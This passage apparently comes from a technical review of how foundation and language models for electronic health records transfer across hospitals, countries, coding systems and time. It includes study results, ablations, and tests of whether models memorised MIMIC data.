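Patients differ in age, in their illnesses and in how often an outcome occurs. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, worked with children admitted to Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, whose median age was 7, and with adults in MIMIC-IV, whose median age was 56. Of the children, 0.6% died in hospital, compared with 3.6% of the adults. A model that learned its risks from the adults would probably predict too many deaths among the children. If the outcome rate were the only difference, a hospital could correct each predicted risk p through its odds:

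p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Here b is the outcome rate at the old site and b′ the rate at the new one. A predicted risk of 10% in Boston would become 1.8% in Toronto. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it can't fix a poor ranking, which may occur if high potassium usually has other causes in children.

The outcomes a model predicts depend partly on how staff give care. Suppose one hospital admits everyone with a potassium of 5.8, while another repeats the test and sends most of them home. A patient's record could look the same at both, but a model that correctly predicts her admission at the first would usually be wrong at the second. The same problem can arise within one hospital over time, as drugs, guidelines and coding rules change.

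Studies of transfer also differ in how much they adapt the model to the new site. Some apply the whole predictor unchanged. Others keep the pretrained model but fit a new linear probe, which needs local labels, and some continue the pretraining, which needs many local records. Good results with either of these last two methods don't show that a hospital could use a predictor trained elsewhere as it is.

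### Codes outside the vocabulary

When an event's code is missing from a model's fixed vocabulary, developers usually drop the event, and the model makes its prediction as if it had never happened.

Most clinical events in UK Biobank are lost when the records are mapped to the codes CLMBR-T-base uses. The model covers 26,249 distinct codes, and the British records contain 50,702. Hegselmann and colleagues could map only 7,969 of the British codes (16%) to the model's list. These account for 25% of the clinical events, so the model receives only about 47 of the roughly 187 events in the average participant's record. With the same losses, it would receive one or two of Ruth's six events.

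The researchers repeated the Stanford comparison with all the labelled British participants. They also ran Qwen3-Embedding-8B again on only the codes that CLMBR-T-base can process, to separate the effect of vocabulary from other differences between the models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Death | Hospitalisation | 23 new diagnoses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, all codes | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
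| Text embeddings, CLMBR's codes only | 0.806 | 0.687 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| CLMBR-T-base | 0.801 | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Counts with boosted trees | 0.780 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.708 |

With all codes, the text embeddings led CLMBR-T-base by 0.015. With the restricted list they led by 0.007, so about half of the original lead came from vocabulary coverage. Qwen was significantly better on six of 25 tasks with all codes and on two with the restricted list. CLMBR-T-base was not significantly better on any task in either comparison.

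The share of Qwen's lead that vocabulary coverage explains depends on how the tasks are averaged. The last column gives death and hospitalisation each as much weight as the 23 diseases combined. If all 25 tasks count equally, the lead is about 0.023 with all codes and 0.016 with the restricted list, so vocabulary coverage explains only about a third of it. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the rest to slightly better generalisation, but Qwen's far larger size may also contribute.

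Losing three quarters of the events reduced performance surprisingly little. Qwen's score fell by 0.008, and CLMBR-T-base still beat the count-based model on average. This fits the evidence from Stanford that much of the information in a record appears in several places. The kind of prediction may also help explain the small drop, since age alone is a strong predictor of death and illness among middle-aged people.

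The boosted trees trained on counts scored highest at predicting hospitalisation but did very badly at predicting new diagnoses. Hegselmann and colleagues think this is because boosted trees learn poorly from outcomes as rare as most of these diseases.

### DescEmb and the idea of a shared language

Researchers proposed replacing codes with their descriptions before today's large language models existed. Hur, Lee and colleagues tested this on two American intensive-care databases with completely different codes in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (2022). In MIMIC-III, an infusion of the heart drug nitroglycerin can be recorded as item 222056, 30049 or 30121, because the records come from two bedside systems. In eICU, which covers many hospitals, the same infusion is recorded as "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)".

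A conventional network looks up each code in a table with one row per code, so these four entries start out unrelated. DescEmb instead runs each description through a small text encoder:

code-based: c = E(code)  
DescEmb: z = B(description)

E is the lookup table and B is the encoder. A second network predicts the outcome from the sequence of embeddings. The encoder can process any description in a language it was trained on, so developers can train on one hospital's records and test on another's, or pool both, without first matching the hospitals' codes.

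A text encoder may split a number such as 1351 into 13 and 51, so Hur and colleagues also tried splitting numbers into single digits and marking each digit's place.

On five prediction tasks, the best version of DescEmb beat the best code-based model by an average of 2.6 percentage points of AUPRC. The size of the lead depended on how the code-based model received measured values. In predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, the code-based model scored at most 0.228 in its simplest form and 0.334 when a separate small network processed the values, while DescEmb scored 0.400. That DescEmb model was a small network with no language pretraining, so knowledge from general text can't explain the gain on that task. The researchers reported that models could move between the two databases with little loss and often did better than models trained on a single one.

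### From Britain to Finland and New York

In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a predictor trained in one country works in another without retraining. Their model, GRASP, uses a language model only once, when OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns the description of every OMOP concept into an embedding. The researchers store these embeddings in a table, so no patient data leave the hospital. A transformer then uses the embeddings of a person's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions to produce risk scores for 21 diseases and for death.

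GRASP learns from the Cox model, a standard method for predicting when events happen. It assumes that a person's rate of an outcome at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^r

where h₀ is a baseline rate shared by everyone and r is the person's score. Each time someone has the event, training adds this to the loss:

− log( e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j) )

Here r_i is that person's score, and the sum is over everyone still under observation and free of the event at that moment. The baseline h₀ cancels out, so the model learns only people's relative risks.

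Predicted risks need recalibration abroad because the model's score doesn't include the baseline risk. Suppose Ruth's score means that her rate of heart failure is twice the baseline rate. If the baseline risk over ten years is 2%, her own risk is 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%. In a country where the baseline is 5%, it is 9.8%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the C-index, is the same in both countries. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade-press summary of the study, reports that calibration was comparable across the datasets after the researchers recalibrated the predictions with age, sex and the model's risk score.

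GRASP was trained on 391,921 UK Biobank participants and tested on 253,991 people in FinnGen, a Finnish project that links health registers with genetic data, and on 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The comparison models included the same transformer with random numbers in place of the language embeddings, and XGBoost, a version of boosted trees. The analysis excluded the two years after the starting date for all models, because an outcome might already be under investigation then.

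Language embeddings made little difference within the UK. In *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, the average gain in C-index over a model with only age and sex was 0.081 for GRASP, 0.078 for XGBoost and 0.069 for the transformer with random embeddings. GRASP was not significantly better on any single outcome.

Outside Britain, GRASP was significantly better than the transformer with random embeddings on 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and five in New York, and about equal on the others. It predicted asthma, chronic kidney disease and heart failure better in both places. GRASP's advantage probably arises because the comparison model's embeddings stay nearly random for concepts that are rare or absent in British records, while GRASP places those concepts near others with similar descriptions.

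Kirchler and colleagues report that GRASP's gain was 88% higher than that of models without language information in Finland, and 47% higher in New York. These percentages compare gains in C-index over age and sex alone, not the C-indices themselves. If age and sex alone reached 0.700 and the comparison model reached 0.730, a gain 88% higher than 0.030 would be 0.056, which would put GRASP at 0.756. It would then rank 75.6% of the usable pairs of patients correctly instead of 73.0%, a useful improvement but a much smaller one than "88% higher" suggests.

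GRASP did best when the new hospital had already mapped its codes to OMOP. With mapped diagnoses in New York, its average gain over age and sex was 0.056. When the researchers gave it the hospital's own American ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes, the gain fell to 0.036 and performance was worse on nine of the 22 outcomes. XGBoost couldn't run on the unmapped codes because its features are tied to particular codes. Descriptions therefore make transfer possible without mapping, but in this test the gain was more than a third smaller without it.

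For 62% of the diseases, GRASP's predictions correlated significantly more strongly with polygenic scores, which estimate risk from a person's genes. These scores don't depend on how a hospital keeps its records, so the result suggests that GRASP learned something about disease as well as about coding.

Simple models can also transfer between countries, however. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* (2025) describes scores for 13 common diseases, trained with elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors. The data covered 845,929 people in Finland, the UK and Estonia. Most of the scores worked well in the other countries without retraining. A new transfer method should therefore have to outperform both a plain regression on harmonised data and a neural network with random embeddings.

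### Adapting a code-sequence model to a new hospital

Defenders of code-sequence models reply that a hospital can adapt a shared model. Guo and colleagues (2024) tested CLMBR-T-base at one hospital in Toronto and one in Boston on eight prediction tasks: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results. Both hospitals' data were already in OMOP format. The researchers tested the model unchanged and after further pretraining on each hospital's records. With both versions, a logistic regression trained on local labels made the predictions.

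For comparison, they trained boosted trees on counts and pretrained models from scratch at each hospital. They also used the Boston-pretrained model in Toronto and the Toronto-pretrained model in Boston. The table gives the plain average of the eight AUROCs.

| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on local counts | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Stanford's model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.826 |
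| Stanford's model, continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| Local model, pretrained from scratch | 0.899 | 0.848 |
| The other hospital's model, unchanged | 0.851 | 0.782 |
| The other hospital's model, continued pretraining | 0.886 | 0.820 |

Stanford's model was significantly better than the tree-based models at both hospitals only after further pretraining on local data. It was then about as good as a model built there from scratch. With 10% of Toronto's pretraining data, or 40% of Boston's, the adapted model did not perform significantly differently from a local model pretrained on all of it. That is roughly 160,000 patients in Toronto and 116,000 in Boston, so a hospital still needs a sizeable archive. Continued pretraining was also 58% to 70% faster than pretraining from scratch.

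The gains were larger when labels were scarce. Across training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, the unchanged model's AUROC averaged 13% higher than the trees', and the adapted model's averaged 19% higher. With 64 examples per class, the adapted model matched trees trained on all the local labels.

One task inflates the Toronto result. Only 92 of the 37,960 children had dangerously low sodium, so the test set probably contained about 14 of them. The trees scored 0.783 on this task, with a confidence interval from 0.579 to 0.957, and the adapted model scored 0.957. Without this task, the adapted model's lead over the trees falls from 0.048 to 0.030.

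The trees had the highest AUROC for long stays at both hospitals. Local habits may be one reason, but long stays are also by far the most common of the eight outcomes, so the trees had more positive cases to learn from.

The model did well although it missed many events. Even with the data in OMOP format, it processed 50.9% fewer events in Toronto than the local model did, and 30.9% fewer in Boston. Continued pretraining adjusts the weights but doesn't add codes to the list the model recognizes. As in UK Biobank, losing many events reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

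Results from swapping models between hospitals suggest that the original pretraining data matter too. Stanford's data include children as well as adults, while MIMIC-IV contains only adults. In Toronto, the Boston model did no better than the tree-based models until it had further training on data from local children. In Boston, the Toronto model did clearly worse than the tree-based models.

The study weakens the claim that a fixed vocabulary limits a model to the hospital where it was trained, at least for hospitals that have mapped their data to OMOP. It didn't include a text-based model, so it can't show whether adapting CLMBR-T-base works better than using Qwen's embeddings.

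### From Taiwan to the United States

Insurance claims from another country differ more from the hospital records a model is tested on. In *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Zhang pretrained small transformers on the records of almost four million people in Taiwan's national health insurance database, covering 1996 to 2013, and tested them on MIMIC-IV and EHRSHOT. Zhang used a separate model for each outcome and trained it to give similar embeddings to Taiwanese patients who went on to have the same outcome. The models had therefore learned from millions of Taiwanese outcome labels before they were applied to American patients.

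The American codes had to fit the Taiwanese vocabulary. When an EHRSHOT code had no direct mapping, Zhang used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to find the Taiwanese code with the closest description, and kept the pair only if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

On MIMIC-IV, a model pretrained on Taiwanese data did better than one with no pretraining and slightly worse than one pretrained on Boston data. The table gives the AUPRC of each after training on American labels.

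| Task | No pretraining | Taiwan | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |

For predicting death and long stays, pretraining on the Taiwanese records gave about two thirds to three quarters of the improvement that pretraining on local records did. For predicting readmission, there was almost no improvement to transfer, since even local pretraining added only 0.008.

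On EHRSHOT, the results differed by type of outcome. The next table compares the AUPRC of the Taiwanese models with the best published AUPRC for each setting among CLMBR and three count-based models.

| Task | Training data | Best published result | Taiwanese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 16 per class | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| Heart attack | all labels | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Hypertension | 16 per class | 0.224 | 0.266 |
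| Hypertension | all labels | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 per class | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| Pancreatic cancer | all labels | 0.472 | 0.305 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16 per class | 0.297 | 0.243 |
| Readmission within 30 days | all labels | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 16 per class | 0.181 | 0.090 |
| Transfer to intensive care | all labels | 0.324 | 0.138 |

With 16 examples per class, the Taiwanese models did better at predicting all five new diagnoses in the study, including lupus and high blood lipids. They did much worse at predicting transfer to intensive care at every training size. Zhang suggests that the onset of disease depends on biology, which populations largely share, while readmission and intensive care also depend on local admission rules, discharge practices and free beds. The experiments did not test this explanation.

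At least two other explanations are possible. The Taiwanese models learned from diagnoses, procedures and drugs, not from laboratory values, and a patient's latest results probably matter more for predicting a transfer to intensive care than for predicting a heart attack in the next year. Readmission was also defined differently. Zhang's Taiwanese label measures the time between two admissions and leaves out each patient's last stay, so patients who never came back don't count as negative examples. EHRSHOT counts a return within 30 days of discharge. A model could do badly on the American task partly because it learned to predict readmission under a different definition.

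The comparison on diseases also gives the Taiwanese models an advantage. They had been trained on Taiwanese labels for the same outcome, unlike the published models, and the published count-based models were the older, weaker versions. The results are therefore stronger evidence that foreign labels help when local ones are scarce than that this kind of pretraining is better than CLMBR's.

### One model for several languages

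Writing records as text removes the need to match codes between hospitals, but hospitals write in different languages. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (Hur, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven datasets with nearly 298,000 stays, mostly in intensive care. Four of the datasets are American, one is Dutch, and the Swiss and Austrian ones are in German. The models used data from the first 12 hours of each stay to predict death, length of stay, kidney injury and laboratory results.

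The best method translated Dutch and German words into English with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained a text-based model on all the data. The comparison model used 48 variables that people had matched by hand across the seven datasets. The table gives the average AUROC across the seven sites.

| Model | Trained on each site alone | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hand-matched variables | 0.780 | 0.774 |
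| Text, untranslated, English tokeniser | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Text, multilingual tokeniser | 0.773 | 0.783 |
| Text, translated into English | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling the sites' data improved the text-based models and made the model with hand-matched variables slightly worse. Hur and colleagues suggest that 48 shared variables give a model little to learn from other sites, while the text keeps most of what each hospital recorded. But the differences are small. The best pooled model scored only 0.008 higher than the hand-matched model trained on each site alone, and translation added 0.004, less than the variation between training runs. Every test site had also contributed training data, so these scores don't show how a model would do at a hospital outside the seven.

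In a separate test that came closer to that question, researchers trained a model on one dataset and then fine-tuned it on 10% of another's training data. The translated text model and the model using hand-matched variables did about equally well, and neither was consistently ahead across pairs of hospitals. The text model took less labour because nobody had to match variables by hand.

### Drift over time

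A model can also become outdated at the hospital that built it. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis warning model as an example. Its developers used records from 2013 to 2015. When a Michigan hospital system evaluated it on data from 2018 and 2019, it did worse than expected and set off many false alarms.

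To measure drift at Stanford, researchers trained two logistic regressions on admissions from 2009 to 2012. One used counts, and the other used embeddings from an early CLMBR pretrained on records from the same years. The researchers tested both models on patients from 2009 to 2012, 2013 to 2016 and 2017 to 2021.

The count-based model clearly got worse in later years at two of the four tasks, predicting long stays and transfers to intensive care. On long stays, its AUROC fell by an average of 4.5%, against 1.3% for CLMBR. On transfers to intensive care, its AUROC had fallen by 8.0% by 2017–2021, against 3.3% for CLMBR. On readmission, CLMBR's AUROC fell more, by 7.3% against 4.4% for the count-based model, and CLMBR was not better in the original years either. Calibration results were mixed, so a hospital that acts on predicted risks would still need to check them from time to time.

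CLMBR held up better in later years when the researchers pretrained it on more patients, from 36,000 up to 1.8 million. However, the larger sets also included records from closer to the test period, so some of the improvement may come from more recent data rather than more data.

Changes in coding rules can cause sudden drops in accuracy. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) reports that accuracy declined slightly over the years and then fell markedly after October 2015, when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The Stanford data were in OMOP format, which probably softened the effect of the switch. In principle, a text-based model should also cope well, because the descriptions of a disease such as hypertension are nearly the same in both versions. Neither of these two studies included such a model, so they don't show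 whether language models lose accuracy more slowly over time than models trained on codes.

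## How much the meaning of the words contributes

Text-based models can use another hospital's codes because the codes come with descriptions, but this doesn't show that the meaning of the words improves predictions. A language model may predict well from written-out records because of medical knowledge from its general training, its size, or the patient records it was later trained on. Gupta and colleagues tried to separate these causes with tEHR, a method for training general language models on health records.

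### How tEHR works

tEHR turns each MIMIC-IV patient's history into a timeline of descriptions, values and time gaps, like the one for Ruth. The language model first goes through continued pretraining on the timelines of 291,702 patients. For each outcome, the researchers then add a marker to the end of the timeline and pass the model's internal state at that marker to a linear classifier. They train the classifier and the LoRA corrections together on labelled cases.

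The four outcomes are death in intensive care and death in hospital, both predicted at admission, and return to intensive care and readmission within 30 days, both predicted at discharge. The main comparison model is a 12-layer code-sequence model, called the code transformer here. It was trained to fill in hidden codes in the same patients' records and then fine-tuned for each task. Both models received the same events, up to the latest 2,048. The table gives AUROCs.

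| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tEHR, Mistral-7B | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 | 0.847 |
| tEHR, Qwen3-8B | 0.870 | 0.780 | 0.927 | 0.764 | 0.835 |
| tEHR, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.822 | 0.738 | 0.903 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| Code transformer | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| CLMBR-T-base, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
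| CLMBR-T-base, linear probe | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.777 |
| Counts with boosted trees | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 | 0.785 |

tEHR with Mistral-7B scored highest on every task, but its average lead over the code transformer is only 0.018. With Qwen3-8B, a language model of similar size, the lead shrinks to less than 0.01, and with Qwen3-0.6B it disappears. The choice of language model therefore matters about as much as the choice between words and codes. The count-based model uses neither test values nor time periods, so it is weaker than the ones in the Stanford and Columbia comparisons.

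The reported standard deviations are around 0.001, but they reflect only variation between three training runs on the same data. The test set for predicting death in intensive care includes 715 deaths, so an AUROC of 0.887 has a standard error of about 0.008. Testing all models on the same patients cancels part of this error when they are compared, so a lead of 0.021 is probably real, though the researchers report no significance test.

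CLMBR-T-base did well considering how little of each record it could use. The public program that converted MIMIC-IV to its vocabulary found a match for 79.4% of events, and the model's window holds only 496 events. After fine-tuning, its AUPRC for death in hospital was 0.328, compared with 0.333 for tEHR and 0.281 for the code transformer.

tEHR's predicted risks were also well calibrated for the two readmission tasks, with slopes of 1.01 and 1.03. For death in hospital its slope was 0.85, so its high predictions were too high, and the code transformer was better at 1.07. Fine-tuned CLMBR-T-base had slopes between 0.49 and 0.74. Its Brier score for readmission within 30 days was 0.181, which is worse than the 0.167 that a model would get by giving every patient the average risk of 21%.

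tEHR and the code transformer took almost the same time to train on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. tEHR needed 85 hours of continued pretraining and 26 hours of fine-tuning to predict death in intensive care, while the code transformer needed 96 hours of pretraining and 16 of fine-tuning. These figures exclude the general pretraining that the French company Mistral did on the language model behind tEHR. tEHR is much slower at prediction, taking 301 milliseconds per patient compared with 8.8 for the code transformer.

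### Removing words, numbers and times

Gupta and colleagues changed one part of the text at a time to find out which parts tEHR relies on. In one version, they replaced each concept's description with a meaningless identifier, using the same identifier every time the concept appeared. Ruth's potassium results of 4.2 and 5.8 would then both appear under a string such as "x7f2". In another, they shuffled the descriptions among events of the same type in a patient's record, so a potassium result could appear under the name of a creatinine test. A third version omitted the measured values, and a fourth omitted the time gaps.

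| Input to Mistral-7B | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 | 0.847 |
| No time gaps | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.772 | 0.846 |
| No values | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.913 | 0.752 | 0.819 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 | 0.773 |
| Meaningless identifiers | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.769 |

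Removing the time gaps made almost no difference, as in the experiments with code-sequence models. Only readmission prediction got noticeably worse, with AUPRC falling from 0.556 to 0.540. How often and how recently someone has been in hospital may matter more for this task.

Removing the values lowered the average AUROC by 0.028, which is more than tEHR's lead over the code transformer. Part of that lead could therefore come from reading values as numbers instead of bins. However, tEHR keeps only one decimal place, so a troponin result of 0.04, which can be a sign of heart damage, becomes 0.0.

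Both changes to the descriptions lowered AUROC far more, by 0.07 to 0.08, but neither test measures the effect of meaning alone. Shuffling also adds false information. Ruth's potassium of 5.8 is moderately high, but if shuffling labels it as creatinine, 5.8 mg/dL would indicate severe kidney failure. A model could do worse on such a record than on one with no names at all.

A language model that reads the identifiers still has the order of events, the values, and a consistent label for every concept. This is more information than the count-based model gets, yet the language model averaged 0.769 and the count-based model 0.785. In principle, the language model could learn from the records which identifiers come before a death, much as a code-sequence model learns its tokens, but it evidently did not learn this well. The identifiers are random strings, which break into several tokens each and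 are unlike anything in Mistral's original training text. Gupta and colleagues do not state whether they repeated both stages of training on the altered records. If they did not, the model's unfamiliarity with the new format would explain much of the drop.

### The control with code tokens

Gupta and colleagues' strongest evidence for the value of words comes from a version of Mistral-7B that reads codes. They gave each code its own new token, with a randomly initialized embedding, and trained the model in the same two stages. Its AUROC for death in intensive care was 0.772, against 0.887 for the version that reads text. Because both versions use the same network, they conclude that the language model's size alone does not explain the text version's result, and that its knowledge of words contributes.

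The code transformer's result casts doubt on how much the meaning of the words contributes. It scored 0.866 reading one token per code, while Mistral-7B, a far larger model, scored 0.772 with the same kind of input. Mistral-7B's lower score therefore mostly shows that it did not learn the codes properly.

The control model was at a disadvantage in learning the new tokens. The dataset has roughly 15,000 distinct codes, and at 4,096 numbers per embedding the model had to learn about 61 million new numbers from scratch. The rest of the network had been trained only on text, and only the LoRA corrections could adapt it to the new tokens, whereas the code transformer could adjust every weight. The control also had only 5.45 GPU-hours of continued pretraining, compared with 85 for tEHR. Much of that difference comes from shorter sequences, since an event takes one token instead of about seven.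 But training stopped when the validation loss stopped improving, which can happen early if a model has trouble with new embeddings.

The results by task are consistent with this. The control fell furthest behind the code transformer on the tasks with the fewest labelled examples and caught up on the largest task.

| Task | Labelled training cases | Mistral-7B with code tokens | Code transformer | Gap |
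|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 75,050 | 0.772 | 0.866 | 0.094 |
| Return to intensive care | 75,723 | 0.703 | 0.773 | 0.070 |
| Death in hospital | 279,117 | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.040 |
| Readmission | 426,418 | 0.766 | 0.765 | −0.001 |

Four tasks are too few to prove a trend, and they differ in other ways. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the new embeddings were undertrained and fine-tuning on many cases made up for it.

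The gap of 0.115 between text and code tokens in predicting death in intensive care therefore greatly overestimates what words add. The text model's lead over the code transformer, 0.021 on that task and 0.018 on average, is a more realistic estimate because the code transformer had a fair chance to learn. But this lead doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining task and how they receive test values.

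### Giving a code model a head start from language

If knowledge of words is useful, a code-sequence model might benefit from starting with some of it. Gupta and colleagues ran each code's description through a language model and used the output, instead of random numbers, as the code's initial embedding in the code transformer. They did not change the pretraining or fine-tuning.

This raised the AUROC by only 0.005 for return to intensive care and 0.001 for readmission. It lowered the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.843 for death in intensive care and from 0.911 to 0.897 for death in hospital.

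One likely reason is that the model keeps adjusting the initial embeddings during 96 hours of pretraining on almost 292,000 patients, which is enough to learn how common codes relate without any help from language. An embedding of a short description also carries only a small part of what a language model has learned. For example, the fact that lisinopril can raise potassium links two concepts, and much of the ability to use it is in the language model's layers, which the code transformer doesn't have.

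The idea came from a 2025 pancreatic cancer study by Park and colleagues, which used language-model embeddings of this kind to improve predictions from health records. The two results can both be right. Pancreatic cancer is rare, and its early signs are spread over many codes, some of which appear in only a handful of the cases a model is trained on. Embeddings that already represent two uncommon bile duct disorders as similar could therefore help. MIMIC-IV, by contrast, has thousands of deaths and readmissions, and common codes and test results probably predict most of them.

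In *PANCDetect*, Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) also predicted pancreatic cancer by feeding language-model embeddings to a transformer. They report better results than CancerRiskNet, an earlier model based on diagnosis codes. But PANCDetect adds procedures, drugs and laboratory tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the embeddings.

The PORTER study and Kirchler and colleagues' GRASP study both included a control with random embeddings, which isolates the effect of language embeddings. GRASP's language embeddings were useful mainly outside Britain, which suggests that language helps a code-based model most with codes it has had little chance to learn.

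Gupta and colleagues tested two other shortcuts, which avoid long text by keeping one position per event. One gives each event an embedding from an unchanged language model and trains a small transformer on the sequence. The other converts the event embeddings into inputs for Mistral-7B. The first averaged 0.725 and the second 0.736, both below the simple counts. Neither was pretrained on unlabelled records, so the fairer comparison is with tEHR without that stage, which averaged 0.810. The small transformer scored 0.547 on return to intensive care, which is close to chance. Counts reached 0.713 on the same task, so something probably went wrong in the transformer's training.

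An older experiment suggests that text can help even without outside knowledge. In their work on DescEmb, Hur and colleagues compared a small BERT encoder pretrained on general text with a small recurrent network that started from random weights. Across five tasks and two databases, the pretrained encoder had the higher AUPRC in four cases, the recurrent network had the higher AUPRC in five, and they tied in one. They also trained the same BERT encoder from random weights on one of the databases, eICU. Pretraining on general text improved the AUPRC by 0.023 on diagnoses, 0.026 on readmission and 0.011 on death, and by practically nothing on length of stay. Larger encoders, and encoders pretrained on biomedical text, were no better than the smallest.

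Descriptions can help in two ways. Entries that both contain "nitroglycerin" share part of their input, so a model can learn from the records alone that they are related. General pretraining adds information about what the word means outside the records. Replacing words with identifiers or code tokens removes both benefits, so the tEHR experiments can't separate their effects. However, the encoders in the DescEmb study were very small by current standards, and Mistral-7B encodes far more medical knowledge.

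### Why fine-tuning helped here

Hegselmann and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on at most 256 patients per task worked no better than a linear probe on the same models. In tEHR, fine-tuning made a large difference. The table shows Mistral-7B's average AUROC on the four tasks for each combination of training stages.

| | Original weights | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
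| Linear classifier only | 0.762 | 0.782 |
| Classifier and fine-tuning | 0.810 | 0.847 |

The unchanged language model with a classifier on top did worse than simple counts, despite its general knowledge. Fine-tuning raised its score by 0.048, continued pretraining by 0.020, and the two together by 0.085. Training on records therefore added several times the 0.018 difference between tEHR and the code transformer.

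The tEHR tasks differ from the few-shot tests most obviously in the number of labels. Even the smallest has 75,050 training cases, including 5,881 deaths, which is enough to adjust millions of weights without fitting noise. Continued pretraining had also already adapted the model to the format of the records. This pretraining helped least on readmission, the task with the most labelled cases, where skipping it lowered the score by only 0.007.

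The linear probe was also weaker in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which left more room for fine-tuning to improve on it. They used Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to produce embeddings, and read its internal state at a marker that they had added themselves. Hegselmann and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which its developers had trained to produce embeddings.

How the model gives its answer matters too. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to reply with a 1 or a 0, without an added classifier or continued pretraining. This version averaged 0.747, slightly worse than the classifier on the unchanged model, despite having the same tens of thousands of labels. The benefit of fine-tuning is not specific to language models, since it raised the average of CLMBR-T-base from 0.777 to 0.825, almost exactly the same gain as for Mistral-7B without continued pretraining.

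*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from MIMIC-IV, is another example of what training on records can add. Models have to name a patient's diagnoses from what the hospital knew at admission. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on such cases had an F1 score of 0.51 on diagnoses that the early evidence supported. Without training on the task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.40 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.28. The difference was largest for diagnoses that the record did not mention by name. The fine-tuned model found 56% of these, and the general models found 9% to 31%.

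Part of the small fine-tuned model's lead comes from learning how many diagnoses a hospital usually records. It named 1.2 per patient, while Claude Opus 4.8 named almost six. When each model could name up to five, Claude found 81% of the supported diagnoses, GPT-5.5 found 77% and the fine-tuned model found 54%. General medical knowledge is clearly useful, but it doesn't include a particular hospital's coding habits.

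### Whether the language models had already seen the data

A language model may also do well on MIMIC-IV because its original training text included some of the dataset. PhysioNet, the website that hosts MIMIC-IV, requires users to complete a course on research with human subjects and to sign an agreement. The same requirements apply to files derived from the records, according to *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026). These requirements make large-scale leaks less likely than with a dataset anyone can download, but thousands of researchers have worked with MIMIC, and text derived from it circulates widely.

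The usual test for this is to give a model the beginning of a document and see whether it continues word for word. *EarlyDx* cut radiology reports from MIMIC in half and compared each continuation with the real second half. It also compared each one with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists reuse many phrases. Nemotron-550B, an open model from Nvidia, never reproduced ten tokens in a row. GPT-5.5 matched 6.3% of the ten-token sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 matched 3.2%, while the random reports gave 0% for both. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be a standard phrase, and the samples for the two commercial models were small. These results neither show nor rule out that the models had seen the reports.

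Another approach, membership inference, checks whether a model finds the correct answers more probable for records in its training data than for records outside it. *Osler* (2026) is a family of medical models for which 35.4% of the training data came from MIMIC-IV. Before this training, the original language models already separated the training records from the later test records with an AUROC of about 0.54. The two sets came from different years and differed slightly in wording and patients. A score slightly above 0.5 is therefore not evidence of a leak unless the two groups of records are alike. The developers also prompted the smaller Osler model with the openings of 300 MIMIC discharge notes, and it reproduced none of the notes.

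A model could also benefit from having seen a dataset in training without being able to recite it. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) introduced four memorisation tests for tables and found that language models had seen many popular tables in training. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argued that tests of verbatim recall miss too much. They asked models to choose among five ways to fill in a row's hidden values, or to pick the one real row out of five. They then repeated the questions with the column names replaced by labels such as "f1" and the categories by anonymous codes. They tested seven models, including Mistral 7B and three from the Qwen family, and found evidence of contamination in four of eight public datasets.

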